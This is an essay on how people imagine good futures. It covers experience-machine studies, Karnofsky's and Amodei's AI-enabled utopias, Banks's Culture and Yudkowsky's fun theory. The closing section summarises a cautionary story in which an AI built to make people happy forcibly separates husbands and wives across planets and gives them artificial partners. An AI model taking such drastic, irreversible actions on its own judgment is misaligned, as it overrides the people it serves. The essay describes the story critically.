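Most of Hornsey's participants turned down maximal happiness. Nozick expected people to turn down his experience machine too, although it would give them any experiences they liked. He thought people want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and somebody floating in a tank is neither brave nor cowardly. Finally, in his view, they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

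But plugging in also means leaving one's present life, and people may refuse for that reason alone. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tried to separate the two motives by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine learning that somebody had connected them to an experience machine by mistake, and that everything they remembered came from a computer program. In the story, they could stay connected or wake up in reality.

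He told some students nothing about their real lives, and 46 per cent of them chose to stay in the machine. When he told others that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay. He told a third group that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and half still chose to stay.

These results are hard to explain with any simple account of what people value. Most of the prisoners should have left if contact with reality mattered more than anything else, and most of the artists should have left if only pleasant experience mattered, assuming they expected to enjoy Monaco. Many students seem to have wanted to keep the life they knew. This preference is not necessarily a bias, because a student who stays keeps her relationship with someone she thinks of as her mother, even if that mother is part of the program. De Brigard's groups were small,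 so the exact percentages matter less than the large difference between the prisoners and the others.

Later experiments support the same conclusion. In 2014 the philosopher Dan Weijers found that more than four in five participants refused Nozick's original offer, but opinion was fairly evenly split when he asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his time in such a machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven reported in 2018 that people were more willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to enter a machine that did so. Some of the resistance to Nozick's offer may therefore come from dislike of the machine itself.

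The experiments weaken the experience machine argument against hedonism, because people can refuse the machine without thinking that anything besides pleasure is good for them. But the experiments don't show that hedonism is true. Just over half of the students who knew nothing about their real lives still chose to leave the machine, and at least some of them presumably did so because they wanted their lives to be real.

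### The reversal test

De Brigard's experiment reverses the starting point to find out whether people are attached to it. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord had proposed a more general method, the reversal test, in 2006. Suppose someone thinks that increasing some quantity would make things worse. We then ask her whether decreasing it would make things better. If she thinks a change in either direction would be bad, she must believe that the present level is at or near the best one, and she should be able to explain why. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

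Some present levels pass the test. A doctor can explain why a patient's body temperature should be neither much higher nor much lower, because the body works best within a narrow range. The cost of change can also be a reason to keep things as they are. A country that drives on the left might have no reason to think the left is better, but moving every road sign would still be expensive.

A participant in Hornsey's survey who chose to live for 120 years with eternal youth presumably thinks that 80 years would be too short and 200 too long. Her choice is close to the longest documented human life, that of Jeanne Calment, who died in France at 122. She may feel that she is asking for the longest life a human could have, when it is only about the longest anyone has had so far. Simple attachment to the status quo cannot explain her choice, because life expectancy in the countries surveyed is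 around 80.

She might have better reasons. She isn't told whether her husband and children would get the pill, and she may not want to outlive them. She might expect to become bored, or fear that she couldn't change her mind if she chose "forever". Researchers could check by asking her to imagine that everyone gets the pill and anyone can stop taking it. If she then chose 500 years, her first answer mostly reflected a fear of losing other people or being trapped, rather than how much life she wanted.

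Bostrom and Ord also proposed a double reversal test, for cases in which the burden of changing might explain why someone prefers the present level. They applied it to intelligence, but it can be adapted to lifespan. Suppose people already live for 120 healthy years and a pollutant is about to shorten every life by 80 years. Doctors find a treatment that adds 80 years, and everyone takes it, so people still live to 120. Later the pollutant disappears. The treatment is permanent, so people will now live for 200 healthy years unless they take a second drug that brings their lifespan back to 120.

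Someone who really thinks that 120 is best should want the second drug. Someone who would refuse it without a new reason probably preferred 120 only because she started there. Hornsey and colleagues did not ask people whether they would take a drug to lose 80 healthy years, but it seems likely that few would.

### Values, modesty or anchoring

The most direct interpretation of these surveys is that people have settled values and want moderate amounts of most good things. The pooled lifespan medians were the same in two separate surveys, which supports this a little. But answers would also be stable if people anchored on the same figure, such as the longest life anyone has heard of.

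People may also ask for less than they want out of modesty, because asking for everything seems greedy. This fits the finding that people in holistic cultures had lower ideals for themselves but not for society. It fits less well with the finding that people in nearly every country chose higher levels for themselves than for their society. That comparison is rough, because the questions about society covered different things, including "absolute ambition in all things", which many people would not want.

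Anchoring on familiar amounts probably explains much of the IQ result and some of the lifespan result. A researcher could test this cheaply by giving half the participants a diagram that runs to 300 and checking whether they choose a higher ideal IQ than the other half. If they did, the original average of 123 would reflect the diagram more than what people want.

The surveys are therefore poor evidence of how good a life people would accept if they could approach it gradually. A woman who chooses a lifespan of 120 years today might reach 119 in good health, with friends and plans for the summer, and want to live longer. The surveys are better evidence of what people fear losing, such as the ability to feel sad at a funeral.

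### Does imagining a utopia change what people do?

Yudkowsky worried that failing to imagine an attractive future drains people's motivation to work for one. In *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) tested a related idea in three studies. They started from a theory that utopias can move people to change their society, lead them to criticise it, or let them escape it in their imagination.

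In the first study, American and British participants spent about five minutes describing their ideal society and then answered questionnaires. Those who thought more often and more favourably about ideal societies were keener to work for change and less satisfied with society as it was. They were also more drawn to escapist daydreams. These findings are correlations, and discontented people may just think about utopia more.

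In the second study, an experiment, prompting people to think about a utopia strengthened their intentions to criticise and change society. The third suggested that the order of thoughts matters. Imagining the ideal first and then comparing it with the present had an effect, but starting with the present did not reliably differ from imagining no utopia. Soon after a short exercise, the researchers measured people's stated intentions, and many such intentions don't lead to action.

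People who are moved to act may also want opposite things. *Utopianism and Politics* (Fernando, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven sets of survey data collected in the United States and Australia between 2015 and 2023. In the United States, utopian thinking was somewhat more common among strong liberals and strong conservatives than among centrists. In Australia it was more common on the left, though the newer data looked more like the American pattern.

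How much a utopia motivates people also depends on its content. Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues (2020), in *Greens or space invaders*, compared a green utopia, where people live in harmony with nature, with a science-fiction utopia built on advanced technology. People associated the green utopia with warmth and other good qualities. It also gave them a stronger sense that their participation could make a difference, which predicted greater motivation to change society. The science-fiction utopia motivated people less, even though they rated it fairly positively. Someone who wants a greener town can plant trees or join a campaign, but it is much less obvious how she could help bring about a world in which machines have ended scarcity.

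## What do the more careful descriptions look like?

After explaining why utopias repel readers, Karnofsky tries to describe some that would not. He sets out a range of worlds, from a conservative one almost identical to the present to a radical one that keeps nothing of it. He doesn't expect any one of them to satisfy most readers, but he hopes each reader will find a point between the two ends where she would be content to stop. He assumes as much wealth, technology and good policy as each world requires, so readers only have to judge whether they would want that world.

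### From no cancer to constant pleasure

The most conservative world is exactly like today's but without cancer. People still grow old, go hungry, fight and die of other things. Almost nobody would object to the change or call the result a utopia.

Each reader then lists other things she considers plainly bad and removes those too. Karnofsky suggests other diseases, hunger, racism, sexism and nonconsensual violence (which would still allow boxing). Since the reader writes the list herself, it should contain nothing she would miss. But one person would remove abortion and another would remove the laws against it, so the longer the lists grow, the less they describe a single world. A list also doesn't explain how anything on it disappears. A world without violence needs some way of stopping violent people, and a reader might dislike the method.

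At the radical end, everyone feels as much pleasure as possible all the time. They might be in a stupor, in a state of calm enlightenment, or reliving one lovely moment forever without remembering the previous times. A simple hedonist should rank this world above all the others. Karnofsky finds it extremely dull, homogeneous and alien, and thinks many people would call it a dystopia, so he includes it only to mark the end of the range.

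### A song that takes fifty years to hear

Karnofsky then describes two intermediate worlds. In the more conservative one, people make art and games far more ambitious than anything possible now. A listener might enter a virtual twentieth century and live about the first fifty years of a fictional man's life. The man marries at about 25, and despite its ups and downs the marriage is a highlight of his life until it slowly falls apart. Soon after the divorce, he wanders into a bar and hears a band play a song that fits the moment perfectly. The simulation ends there, and people judge the whole experience as a song. Another work builds just as elaborately to a perfectly timed meal, and its audience calls it a sandwich. Other people fight realistic wars in which the dead simply leave the game, or play basketball with a professional's abilities.

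Everyone has good health, physical safety and a comfortable minimum of property, whether or not they work. Above that minimum people trade fairly freely, and those who make popular works grow richer. Some people create works, others promote them, manage the money or do repairs, and others only watch and play. A composer who can't find anyone willing to help has to promote her work herself.

Karnofsky deliberately keeps much of what utopian authors usually leave out. No work pleases everyone, so people argue about taste, form cliques and mock one another's favourites. Many want a large following and some never get one, which leaves them nervous, disappointed and jealous. People still fall in love, raise families and practise religion. In a follow-up post, *Utopia links*, Karnofsky suggests picturing this world through television programmes such as *The Great British Baking Show* and *Ted Lasso*,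 in which people care a great deal about a contest but nobody goes hungry or gets shot.

This answers the charge of dullness well, since millions of viewers have worried about whether a cake would collapse. The fifty-year song raises a harder problem, because someone or something has to be the listener's wife. If she is a conscious digital person, the divorce hurts her too, and she may never have agreed to take part. If she feels nothing, he has spent twenty-five years without a real partner, which is close to Nozick's objection to the experience machine. Another participant could play her, but only if both people want to live through the same unhappy marriage.

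The more radical middle world is the same except that meditation and similar practices have made nearly everyone much calmer. A composer whose song fails suffers far less and feels far less jealous of a friend whose song succeeds. Karnofsky admits that this change makes the world feel slightly more dull, homogeneous and alien.

Because the two worlds differ in only one main respect, a reader who prefers the first can ask what she would miss in the second. She may think that people who suffer less when they fail must also care less about succeeding. That would be a real objection to indifference but not to calm, since some calm people care a great deal. Karnofsky quotes a less flattering explanation from the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks people praise peace and prosperity but crave fights through which they might rise above others. On that view, readers prefer the jealous world because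 it still has winners and they imagine being among them. Most of them would be wrong, because not everyone can rise above others. Growth could never satisfy what Keynes called relative needs for the same reason.

### Does every reader have a stopping point?

To Karnofsky, the conservative worlds seem too modest and the radical ones seem to lose too much, so he expects each reader to find a satisfying balance somewhere between them, but it doesn't follow that one exists. Suppose a reader thinks that no world with heartbreak is good enough, but also that people who can't be heartbroken don't really love each other. As she moves from the conservative worlds to the radical ones, the second complaint replaces the first, and she may never find a world that avoids both. Huxley's Savage, who claimed the right to have cancer, would object even to the conservative worlds.

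Much depends on what counts as satisfying. If a world only has to be better than today's, nearly everyone can accept the world without cancer. If a person has to long for it, Karnofsky is a partial counterexample. None of his four worlds feels both plausible and satisfying to him, though a fifth, in which people choose among the other four, somewhat does. He might still like some world between the four that he didn't describe. Researchers could ask readers in a survey to rate all the worlds, then count how many reject every one.

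Karnofsky's better argument, which doesn't depend on the range, is that nobody will choose a utopia from a menu, because societies change step by step and can abandon experiments that fail. Attitudes to casual sex have moved some way towards those in *Brave New World*, yet people who want monogamy can still have it. Someone who lived through the last 300 years of gradual change might feel comfortable with the result, even though it would horrify a visitor straight from 300 years ago.

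But a society can also drift step by step into something bad, and this process protects people only if they would notice. That is difficult when the changes are to the mind, because someone who has acquired great equanimity is unlikely to complain about it, even if she has lost something valuable.

### Amodei's five areas

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, stays close to Karnofsky's list of removed evils but adds dates and numbers. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs in millions of copies, and asks what it could achieve within five to ten years. He leaves out uploaded minds and space travel, partly because he thinks a science-fiction tone puts most people off. He expects some readers to find the result tame and replies that society can absorb only so much change at once.

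In each area, Amodei asks what besides a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Cells can only grow so fast, data may be missing, and laws and habits change slowly. He is most confident about biology, where he thinks roughly one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress. Smarter researchers could have made some of these discoveries earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten.

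His other areas are the mind, poverty, government, and work and meaning. The main claims are these:

| Area | What Amodei thinks might happen |
|---|---|
| Biology and health | Prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease; at least 95 per cent less cancer; prevention of Alzheimer's; lifespans of about 150 years |
| Mind | Cures for most mental illness, and more moments of love, beauty and calm for everyone |
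| Poverty | In a "dream scenario", growth of 20 per cent a year in poor countries |
| Peace and government | Democracies gain the lead in AI and use it to spread freedom, though he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour them |
| Work and meaning | People find meaning mostly in relationships; how they would earn a living is harder to say |

Because these claims are specific, readers can check some of them. Amodei points out that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year. A hundred years at that rate would cut them by 87 per cent, so a 95 per cent reduction goes beyond the trend he cites. He also thinks 20 per cent annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. From his figure of $2,000, ten years would give about $12,400, which is roughly China's level, but five would give only about $5,000. The lifespan claim is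 weaker, since life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century largely because fewer children died, and Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing is a different problem.

A reader can't correct Bostrom's letter in this way because it makes so few claims of this kind. Amodei's precision makes his essay somewhat less appealing, however, since he says much more about what patients would be rid of than about how a healthy woman of 110 would spend her week. Joe Carlsmith warns that utopias built from familiar improvements can be too small. The journalist Kelsey Piper similarly complains that futurists imagine a world a hundred or a thousand times richer in which most people have little to look forward to. Richard Hanania quotes her, with some annoyance, in *Humans Were Never in Control*. Her complaint fits Amodei's account of healthy people better than his account of disease, which would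 give someone with Alzheimer's in the family plenty to look forward to.

Amodei suggests that many attempts to imagine a good world would lead to roughly the one he describes. This is plausible for health, but much less so for his plan for a coalition of democracies to achieve military superiority through AI and set the terms for everyone else. He acknowledges that some people will not share his political choices.

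### Altman's lakes

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a shorter and vaguer description in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). He predicts that people in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He also predicts that intelligence and energy will be "wildly abundant", and that robots may build more robots. The familiar activities make his future less alien, but he rarely says what people would use the abundance for.

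Altman imagines a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago who thinks many modern jobs are fake. He hopes the jobs of a thousand years from now will look even more fake to us and feel important to the people doing them. He also says that people quickly get used to wonders and start demanding bigger ones. He offers this as reassurance that the change will feel manageable, but it also gives us reason to doubt that more wonders will make people much happier. Adaptation is less of a worry for Amodei's vision, because a child who survives malaria is better off even if she never thinks about it.

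The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accuses Altman of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when the default is that it won't be. *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (Ars Technica, 2026) finds many of Altman's statements closer to pitches than to serious thought, and takes the main point of his essay to be that AI is all upside. That is a little unfair, because Altman says that whole classes of jobs will disappear, that developers still have to make AI reliably do what people want, and that no person, company or country should have too much control over it. But he doesn't describe what the 2030s would be like if developers fail.

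More recently, Altman has called for another Renaissance. Koopman (2026) replies in *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance* that AI could then bring elite patronage instead of widespread prosperity, and would prefer another Industrial Revolution. Altman's earlier essay also leaves the question of ownership open, since it mentions lakes without saying who would own the land around them.

### Banks's Culture

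The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined a far more ambitious future than either company head. In his Culture novels, about thirty trillion people live in a galactic civilisation, mostly on enormous artificial rings, and very powerful AIs called Minds run their ships and many of their habitats. The hero of the first novel fights for the Culture's enemies, and Bella Caledonia's *Iain Banks & The Culture* (2011) traces how he comes to see that he chose the wrong side.

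Banks described ordinary life in the Culture more directly in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994). Work is indistinguishable from play or a hobby. Machines too simple to be conscious do the factory jobs, so the Culture exploits no one, human or machine. People can switch off pain, release drugs into their blood by thinking about it, and change sex over about a year. They usually live for 350 to 400 years, though some choose biological immortality. The Culture has no laws, but friends stop inviting a rude person to parties, and a drone follows a murderer for the rest of his life to stop him from killing again.

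Banks suggests that some of these freedoms would reveal faults in the society. If women had worse lives than men, more people would become men, and the imbalance would create pressure for equality. If most citizens spent their time drugged, the Culture would know something was wrong with reality and try to improve it. The first signal seems more reliable than the second, because people who are drugged most of the time may not mind what is wrong.

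Banks thought that people hate feeling useless almost as much as they hate feeling exploited. Citizens of the Culture who only enjoyed themselves would find life slightly empty, so they need Contact, the section that deals with other civilisations. Contact's good works let them feel "vicariously useful". That feeling depends on people elsewhere being worse off. If Contact ever succeeded everywhere, the citizens would lose their good cause and the novels would lose their source of plots. As it is, most citizens rarely meet a Contact ship. Banks expected some readers to find daily life in the Culture very peaceful and others to find it rather disappointing.

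Yudkowsky objects that the Minds leave people too little of importance to do. Citizens can vote on any issue, but machines usually carry out the decisions. Banks writes that people aboard a starship are something between "passengers, pets and parasites", and that even arrogant ships at least pretend to listen to them. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, an essay in The New Atlantis, calls the Minds governors and treats them as central to both the Culture's liberalism and its limits.

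Banks can give so much detail because he doesn't have to show how anyone could reach the society he describes. He calls the physics behind his starships fake, and his humans show no real greed, stupidity or bigotry, which may be an even larger assumption. Amodei nevertheless ends his essay with *The Player of Games*, in which a man from the Culture defeats an emperor at the game that decides who rules the empire. Amodei thinks the Culture's values win because fairness, cooperation and autonomy are hard to argue against. He may be right, but the novel doesn't show that he is, because Banks chose the outcome.

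### What company heads have to gain

Amodei and Altman sell the technology whose benefits they describe. Amodei himself wrote in 2024 that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about all the benefits. According to Nezik's *Börsengang von Anthropic*, Amodei has his essays bound as booklets for visitors. Two months before Anthropic went public in November 2026, Infobae's *Las cambiantes explicaciones sobre la IA del director ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) presented the essays as a record of how Silicon Valley sells its product to a frightened public.

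Amodei could still be right about cancer. A commercial interest is more likely to affect which questions an author asks than whether the answers are correct. He says human scientists are on track, without AI, to eliminate most cancer this century and to cure or prevent most mental illness within 100 years. In these areas, then, AI would mainly bring the cures sooner. But he treats the basic development of AI as inevitable and doesn't ask in the essay whether the slower route would be worth taking to avoid the risks. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to industry leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build it at all.

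The gains may also come with matching harms. Davis (2026), in a post also called *Machines of Loving Grace*, argues that AI that can speed up cancer research tenfold would do the same for scams, surveillance and weapons. He can no longer imagine the benefits outweighing the harms, though he makes no estimate of either. Amodei discusses such dangers mostly in a separate essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), so someone who reads only one of his two essays will get a lopsided view. In the later essay, he describes the earlier one as the dream of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks.

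Readers have more reason to trust what Amodei says against his company's interest, such as his admission that most people may eventually have nothing to contribute to the economy. This test is imperfect, because warning people about AI's power is also a way of advertising it.

In late 2026 the argument moved from what AI might provide to who would be in charge. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that an old Anthropic slide had described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". It also cited a suggestion in an essay by Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people. Amodei presents this as one of several possibilities, all of which he says have many problems, and writes that governments should not hand their economic policy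 to an AI. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) covered his reply that AI could take over many tasks but should not govern. He accused his rivals of using human control as a slogan without changing their products.

Five days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety improved and people became more capable. They also said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. This position suits OpenAI, whose main rival is accused of wanting the opposite, but it would also restrict what OpenAI can sell.

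Both men's later statements are hard to reconcile with the Culture, where the Minds far exceed human intelligence and run much of daily life. Amodei praises its values but rejects government by AI, and Altman's limits would forbid building a Mind, at least for a long time. *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website giving Dean Ball's own views, argues that the industry has plenty of hopeful visions of technology but no visions of the institutions that would go with it. Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do everything better than people, so that human managers only slow it down and have a strong incentive to give up control. Banks at least told his readers who votes and who carries out the decisions, even if some readers would not want to live under that arrangement.

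## What does fun theory say a good life needs?

Karnofsky, Amodei and Banks each described particular worlds, while Yudkowsky tried to list what any world would need for people to keep enjoying their lives. His posts on fun theory first appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias. LessWrong Wiki's *The Fun Theory Sequence* lists 26 posts on the subject. In late January 2009, Yudkowsky condensed their advice into *31 Laws of Fun*.

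One of Yudkowsky's purposes was to answer people who say that a future without today's problems would not be worth reaching. He had in mind Leon Kass and other members of President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, who opposed much longer lives. Yudkowsky thought finding flaws in their arguments was not enough, because their view would keep sounding plausible until somebody described a long life worth living.

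He also wanted to answer theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good God allows suffering. If someone can describe a more pleasant world where people would also learn self-reliance better, then the value of self-reliance cannot explain why blameless people in this world lose both legs in car crashes.

Finally, he wanted to show that human values have many parts. He thought that when people imagine a future without humans, they leave out a few obviously human pleasures, such as the taste of peanut butter, but still imagine minds that enjoy beauty, take satisfaction in finishing a task and get bored with repetition. Those traits are human too, and an AI built for some other purpose might have none of them. His claim about the fragility of value follows from this idea.

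Yudkowsky needed only one convincing example of a better world to answer Kass or a theologian. The claim that every good life needs certain things is much harder to defend, and most objections to the list are objections to that claim.

### An ordinary day, long after the good news

The list begins with a test in which an author imagines a typical day for someone who has lived in utopia for a while, rather than the moment that person first hears about it. A tired and hungry peasant is delighted to learn that in Heaven he will never have to work again and that the streets are gold. Two months later, he may have nothing to do and may no longer notice the streets.

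A related rule warns against filling utopia with things that people think they ought to enjoy. For example, singing hymns forever does not sound like much fun, but believers can't say so because they are supposed to enjoy worship. One reader, who had spent two years at a Bible college, replied that the hymns come from an earlier part of the Book of Revelation than its description of Heaven. Another answered that many people still picture Heaven as endless hymn singing.

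The test is good at identifying worlds that appeal only by contrast with hardship, which was Orwell's complaint about the golden streets, but it is worse at accounting for the harms people have been spared. A woman cured of cancer ten years ago may not think about cancer at all on an ordinary day, but she is alive that day because of the cure.

### Hard problems

*High Challenge* applies the test to the prediction that machines will do all the work, and to the usual answer that people who get bored can play computer games. Games take effort too, so somebody will write a program that plays the difficult parts. It would be simpler to make the games easy, and simplest to give everyone a screen that says "YOU WIN" forever. Almost nobody would want to look at that screen, because much of the fun is in earning gold and experience points, even though players may say they want the rewards themselves.

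Yudkowsky concludes that futurists should aim to replace low-quality work with high-quality work rather than eliminate work. For example, a potter might want a machine to clean her kiln but not to make her pots.

Yudkowsky distinguishes goals that concern the state of the world at one moment from goals that concern how things go over time. Curing cancer is the first kind. Suppose a researcher has worked on a cure for twenty years, learning new skills and making friends, and an alien superintelligence then offers her one for thirty dollars. He thinks she should take it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs any fun left in working on the problem. But once cancer is gone, there is nothing more to do, so curing it cannot be a civilisation's lasting purpose, which requires goals that are good to pursue as well as to achieve.

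One reader objected that brains store memories physically, so the final state of the world already includes a record of the journey. But two people could have identical memories of reaching a summit even if one had climbed it and the other had bought the memory. Anyone who thinks the real climber has something the other lacks cares about more than the final state.

Yudkowsky thinks a good life needs worthwhile challenges, and he uses a race to explain what they require. The other runners must be real, and the runner must have a real chance of losing. She must use her own skill and willpower instead of pressing a button marked "Win". Someone must also experience the race, since a program could act it out trillions of times without anyone feeling anything. A hedonist could accept all this as advice about what people enjoy, but would deny that a real race is better than an equally pleasant fake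 one.

Another rule is that people's actions should have lasting consequences. Someone who plays one superb but unconnected video game after another does not have a life story. This example may underrate games. As another reader pointed out, players can discuss them with friends and carry skills and rivalries from one to the next. Other posts, including "Complex Novelty", "Continuous Improvement" and "In Praise of Boredom", add that challenges must stay new and that each life should keep getting better.

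### Control over one's own life

Hard problems do a person little good if somebody else solves them for her. A later summary of *Living By Your Own Strength* starts with hunter-gatherers, who strung their own bows, wove their own baskets and whittled their own flutes. People today depend on tools that they do not understand and could not make. Modern civilisation needs this specialisation, but a society with power to spare could specialise less and give people time to gain new abilities. On this view, visitors from our time should find the inhabitants of a good future more formidable than themselves. A related principle is that telling people truths they have not yet worked out can spoil the pleasure of discovery.

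*Free to Optimize* begins with stare decisis, the principle that courts follow earlier decisions. This makes courts predictable, which helps people plan. A shopkeeper who knows how judges interpret leases can safely sign one for ten years. If judges decided every case afresh, even a wise one might ruin her. Yudkowsky at first took the principle for respect for the past, which puzzled him because later judges should know more than earlier ones.

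*31 Laws of Fun* applies the same thought to whole lives. People should plan their own futures, and stable rules that are the same for everyone are one way to let them. The designers would concentrate on choosing good rules at the start and then stop adjusting individual lives. This would forbid a machine from secretly steering a shy man towards the woman he would be happiest with. A commenter on the post adds that one person should be able to read all of the law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night, and that modern legal systems fail this standard almost completely.

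In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky applies these ideas to Banks's Culture. He admires the novels and calls Banks "the one to beat", but he complains that citizens who want something just ask a Mind for it, and that they seem to get no smarter in the roughly four hundred years before they choose to die.

His main objection is to the Minds themselves, and he explains it through C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children supposedly save Narnia from the White Witch, but the lion Aslan musters the army before they arrive and later defeats her himself, so the children hardly affect the outcome. Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense without Aslan, because the children could lead the armies themselves.

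Yudkowsky then asks whether readers would prefer the Culture without its Minds if they could keep the same health, wealth and freedom. An imaginary opponent objects that nobody could keep those things without the Minds. Yudkowsky replies that in that case the Minds are a necessary evil, accepted for the sake of everything else.

He thinks cleverer minds become a problem when people have to share a playing field with them. He does not claim that their existence alone makes people despair, and he assumes that in a large enough universe, far greater minds already exist somewhere. People still enjoy playing chess, for example, although computers can beat all of them, but a tournament in which everyone could consult a computer would be pointless.

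Yudkowsky would rather start with a superintelligence that has no feelings and does not meddle, and let people grow more intelligent at a pace that suits them. They could then decide for themselves whether to create anything like a Mind. One reader replied that among six billion people, someone will want to become a Mind immediately and will then overshadow everyone else. Another argued that the Culture needs its Minds to protect it from people who would seize power, as people have done throughout history. A third, Conscious Bob, noted that people leave and join the Culture all the time, so citizens who feel useless do not have to stay.

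The replies about ambition are the hardest to answer. Stable rules need something strong enough to enforce them, and a limit on how fast people may become more intelligent would be very intrusive. Yudkowsky could accept an enforcer that did nothing but enforce the rules, but whoever set that limit would be making a large decision about everyone's future.

### When more options make life worse

Karnofsky's respondents liked the utopia with the most freedom best, but *Harmful Options* argues that an option can hurt people who never take it. If so, giving people more options is not always a safe way to give them control. Yudkowsky imagines a computer game with a side corridor, always in view, that leads past every enemy to the same goal and the same rewards. A player who ignores it still knows, each time she shoots an alien, that there was an easier way. He also imagines a Devil who makes someone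 miserable just by making offers that the victim never accepts.

Yudkowsky also gives psychological reasons why extra options can do harm. According to a later summary of *Harmful Options*, a diner who may order only one dessert will probably be more content choosing from two than from fourteen, and refusing temptation uses up mental energy. *31 Laws of Fun* suggests that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, so those with many options dwell on the ones they gave up. People also make predictable mistakes, and every new option may be another chance to make one. The psychologist Barry Schwartz made a similar case in *The Paradox of Choice*. As RNZ's *Choice overload* (2016) summarises it, endless options can paralyse people with indecision and regret. Even if these effects are weaker than Schwartz and Yudkowsky thought, the corridor would still spoil the game for some players.

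Econlib (2004) asked Schwartz which choices he would eliminate to make people happier. A shorter menu will disappoint somebody, because the dessert that distracts one diner is another's favourite. Anyone designing a utopia faces the same difficulty, which Yudkowsky's list addresses directly only for very dangerous options.

Those cases come from the post "Devil's Offers". If a completely realistic virtual world, or a very pleasant and addictive drug, were always within reach, the freedom to refuse it would be little reassurance, because a person who wanted to avoid it could never have a single moment of weakness. Even with only a one in 10,000 chance of giving in on any given day, she would have about a 5 per cent chance of holding out for eighty years. Over the four centuries of a typical life in the Culture, her chance would be less than one in a million.

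But Yudkowsky does not want society to stop people from ever harming themselves. He suggests that people who can build a gun will know what happens if they fire it, and that a "smothering safety blanket" may be too much interference. He would therefore make dangerous options difficult to unlock. For example, a drug might be available only to someone who had learned enough chemistry to make it. This assumes that good judgement grows with ability, which is doubtful, since doctors and chemists can become addicts.

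### Other people, pain and purpose

Several rules are about how people live together. "Dunbar's Function" bases its rules on the fact that our ancestors lived in bands of around fifty. A woman in such a band had a reasonable chance of being its best singer, and she had some influence over what it did. Today the media show us exceptionally rich and beautiful people as if they lived next door, and one person can hardly argue a national government out of a bad decision. More wealth would not solve the problem of rank, as Keynes saw. Smaller communities might help, because six billion people divided into bands of fifty would have 120 million best singers instead of one. But each singer would have to care more about her own band than about the better singers she could hear elsewhere.

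"Interpersonal Entanglement" is about closer relationships. Other people are some of the most complicated things anyone deals with, and sympathy lets us share their feelings instead of treating them as machines to operate, so a utopia in which people needed each other less would make their lives simpler in a bad way. The list therefore includes a warning against giving people artificially perfect sexual or romantic partners. According to the list, men do not match what women want very well on average, and women do not match what men want very well either. The proposed solution is to nudge what each sex is like and what the other wants closer together until couples can solve the problem themselves.

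The list's points about pain draw on "Serious Stories". An unskilled torturer can cause more pain in thirty seconds than a very skilled lover can cause pleasure in thirty minutes. A better world might correct this imbalance by making pleasure more abundant and keeping pain in proportion to people's mistakes. Touching a hot stove might still cause a painful blister, but glancing away for two seconds would not leave anyone in a wheelchair for life. A better world could also abolish pain altogether. The list leaves open which would be better in reality and claims only that stories need pain.

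Abolishing pain would probably mean altering people's brains, and "Changing Emotions" advises caution. Changes to minds are harder and raise more ethical problems than changes to bodies or surroundings, so designers should first see what they can achieve by changing the environment. If they must alter minds, they should make small changes before large ones. Most people can imagine life with a stronger heart fairly well, but a father would find it much harder to imagine not missing his children when they are away. He therefore cannot easily judge whether he should want that change.

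"Higher Purpose" considers people who find meaning in helping others. In a good future, few people will need help. The Culture solves this problem by helping less fortunate civilisations, but Yudkowsky thinks that cannot be what justifies its citizens' lives. He argues that if life had no point beyond eliminating suffering, people might as well eliminate life. A nurse whose patients had all recovered would need to care about something else, and he suggests friends and family, truth and freedom, or shared projects.

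### "Failed Utopia #4-2"

The sequence also includes a short story, "Failed Utopia #4-2", in which a machine follows many of these rules and still does something terrible. A married man called Stephen Grass wakes up in a stone cell. He is younger and slimmer, and the fingertip he lost in an accident has grown back. He shares the cell with a weeping woman more beautiful than anyone he has met and a withered figure that turns out to be an artificial intelligence. Its maker wanted it to make people happy and gave it 107 precautions, such as not lying and not tampering with anyone's mind.

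The machine has stopped people from ageing, prevented lethal violence and made cake healthy. It has left them without industry so that they will have to rebuild science and technology for themselves. It has also concluded that men and women cannot make each other as happy as possible unless it alters their minds, which it does not want to do. So it has moved all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and created ideal partners for both. The weeping woman is one of these partners and was created five minutes ago. Stephen will not see his wife Helen or his daughter for decades. One of the precautions requires the machine to stop existing once 90 per cent of humanity has asked it to die. This happens almost at once, but everything it has done remains.

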